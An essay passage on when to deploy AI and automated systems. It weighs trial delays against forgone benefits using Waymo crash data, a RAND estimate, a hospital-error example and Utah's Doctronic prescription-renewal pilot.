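Refusing to deploy a system also has a downside if the system would do better than current practice. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars did over 271 million miles. If regulators had required that much driving as proof before the first passenger ride, they would probably have prevented most of that benefit.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In practice, it is hard to know when the cars have reached that point, because showing such a small difference in the death rate would take billions of miles of driving.

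A trial is worth the delay if it is likely to change the decision. Suppose a hospital's staff make 50 serious errors a year, and a new AI system has an 80 per cent chance of cutting this to 25 and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 100. Deploying the system at once would prevent ten errors a year on average (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50). If a trial could show whether the system would reduce errors, the hospital would deploy it only if it did, and would then prevent 20 a year on average (0.8 × 25). A three-month trial would make up for its delay within six months of the start, but a two-year trial would take four years.

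This calculation favours a trial too strongly if the hospital would soon notice a bad system and withdraw it. It also assumes that someone can estimate the benefit, which a system's supporters may exaggerate. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Multiplying the two gives about 37,500 deaths a year, which overstates the number of lives the software would save, because many users would have got their renewal from a doctor anyway and those who cannot afford their medicine would still be unable to buy it. Utah said about three months into the pilot that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

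An AI system should be compared with what would really happen without it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), for example, addresses whether the AI should need access to a patient's full medical record by considering what information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. According to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often renew without speaking to the patient. The state would still have to measure how often those ordinary renewals go wrong.

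The answer may also differ between patients. According to the same proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient in Salt Lake City who can see a doctor tomorrow loses little if the state refuses the software. A patient in a remote county may run out of blood pressure tablets before the next available appointment, so a system with a higher failure rate could be the safer choice for them.
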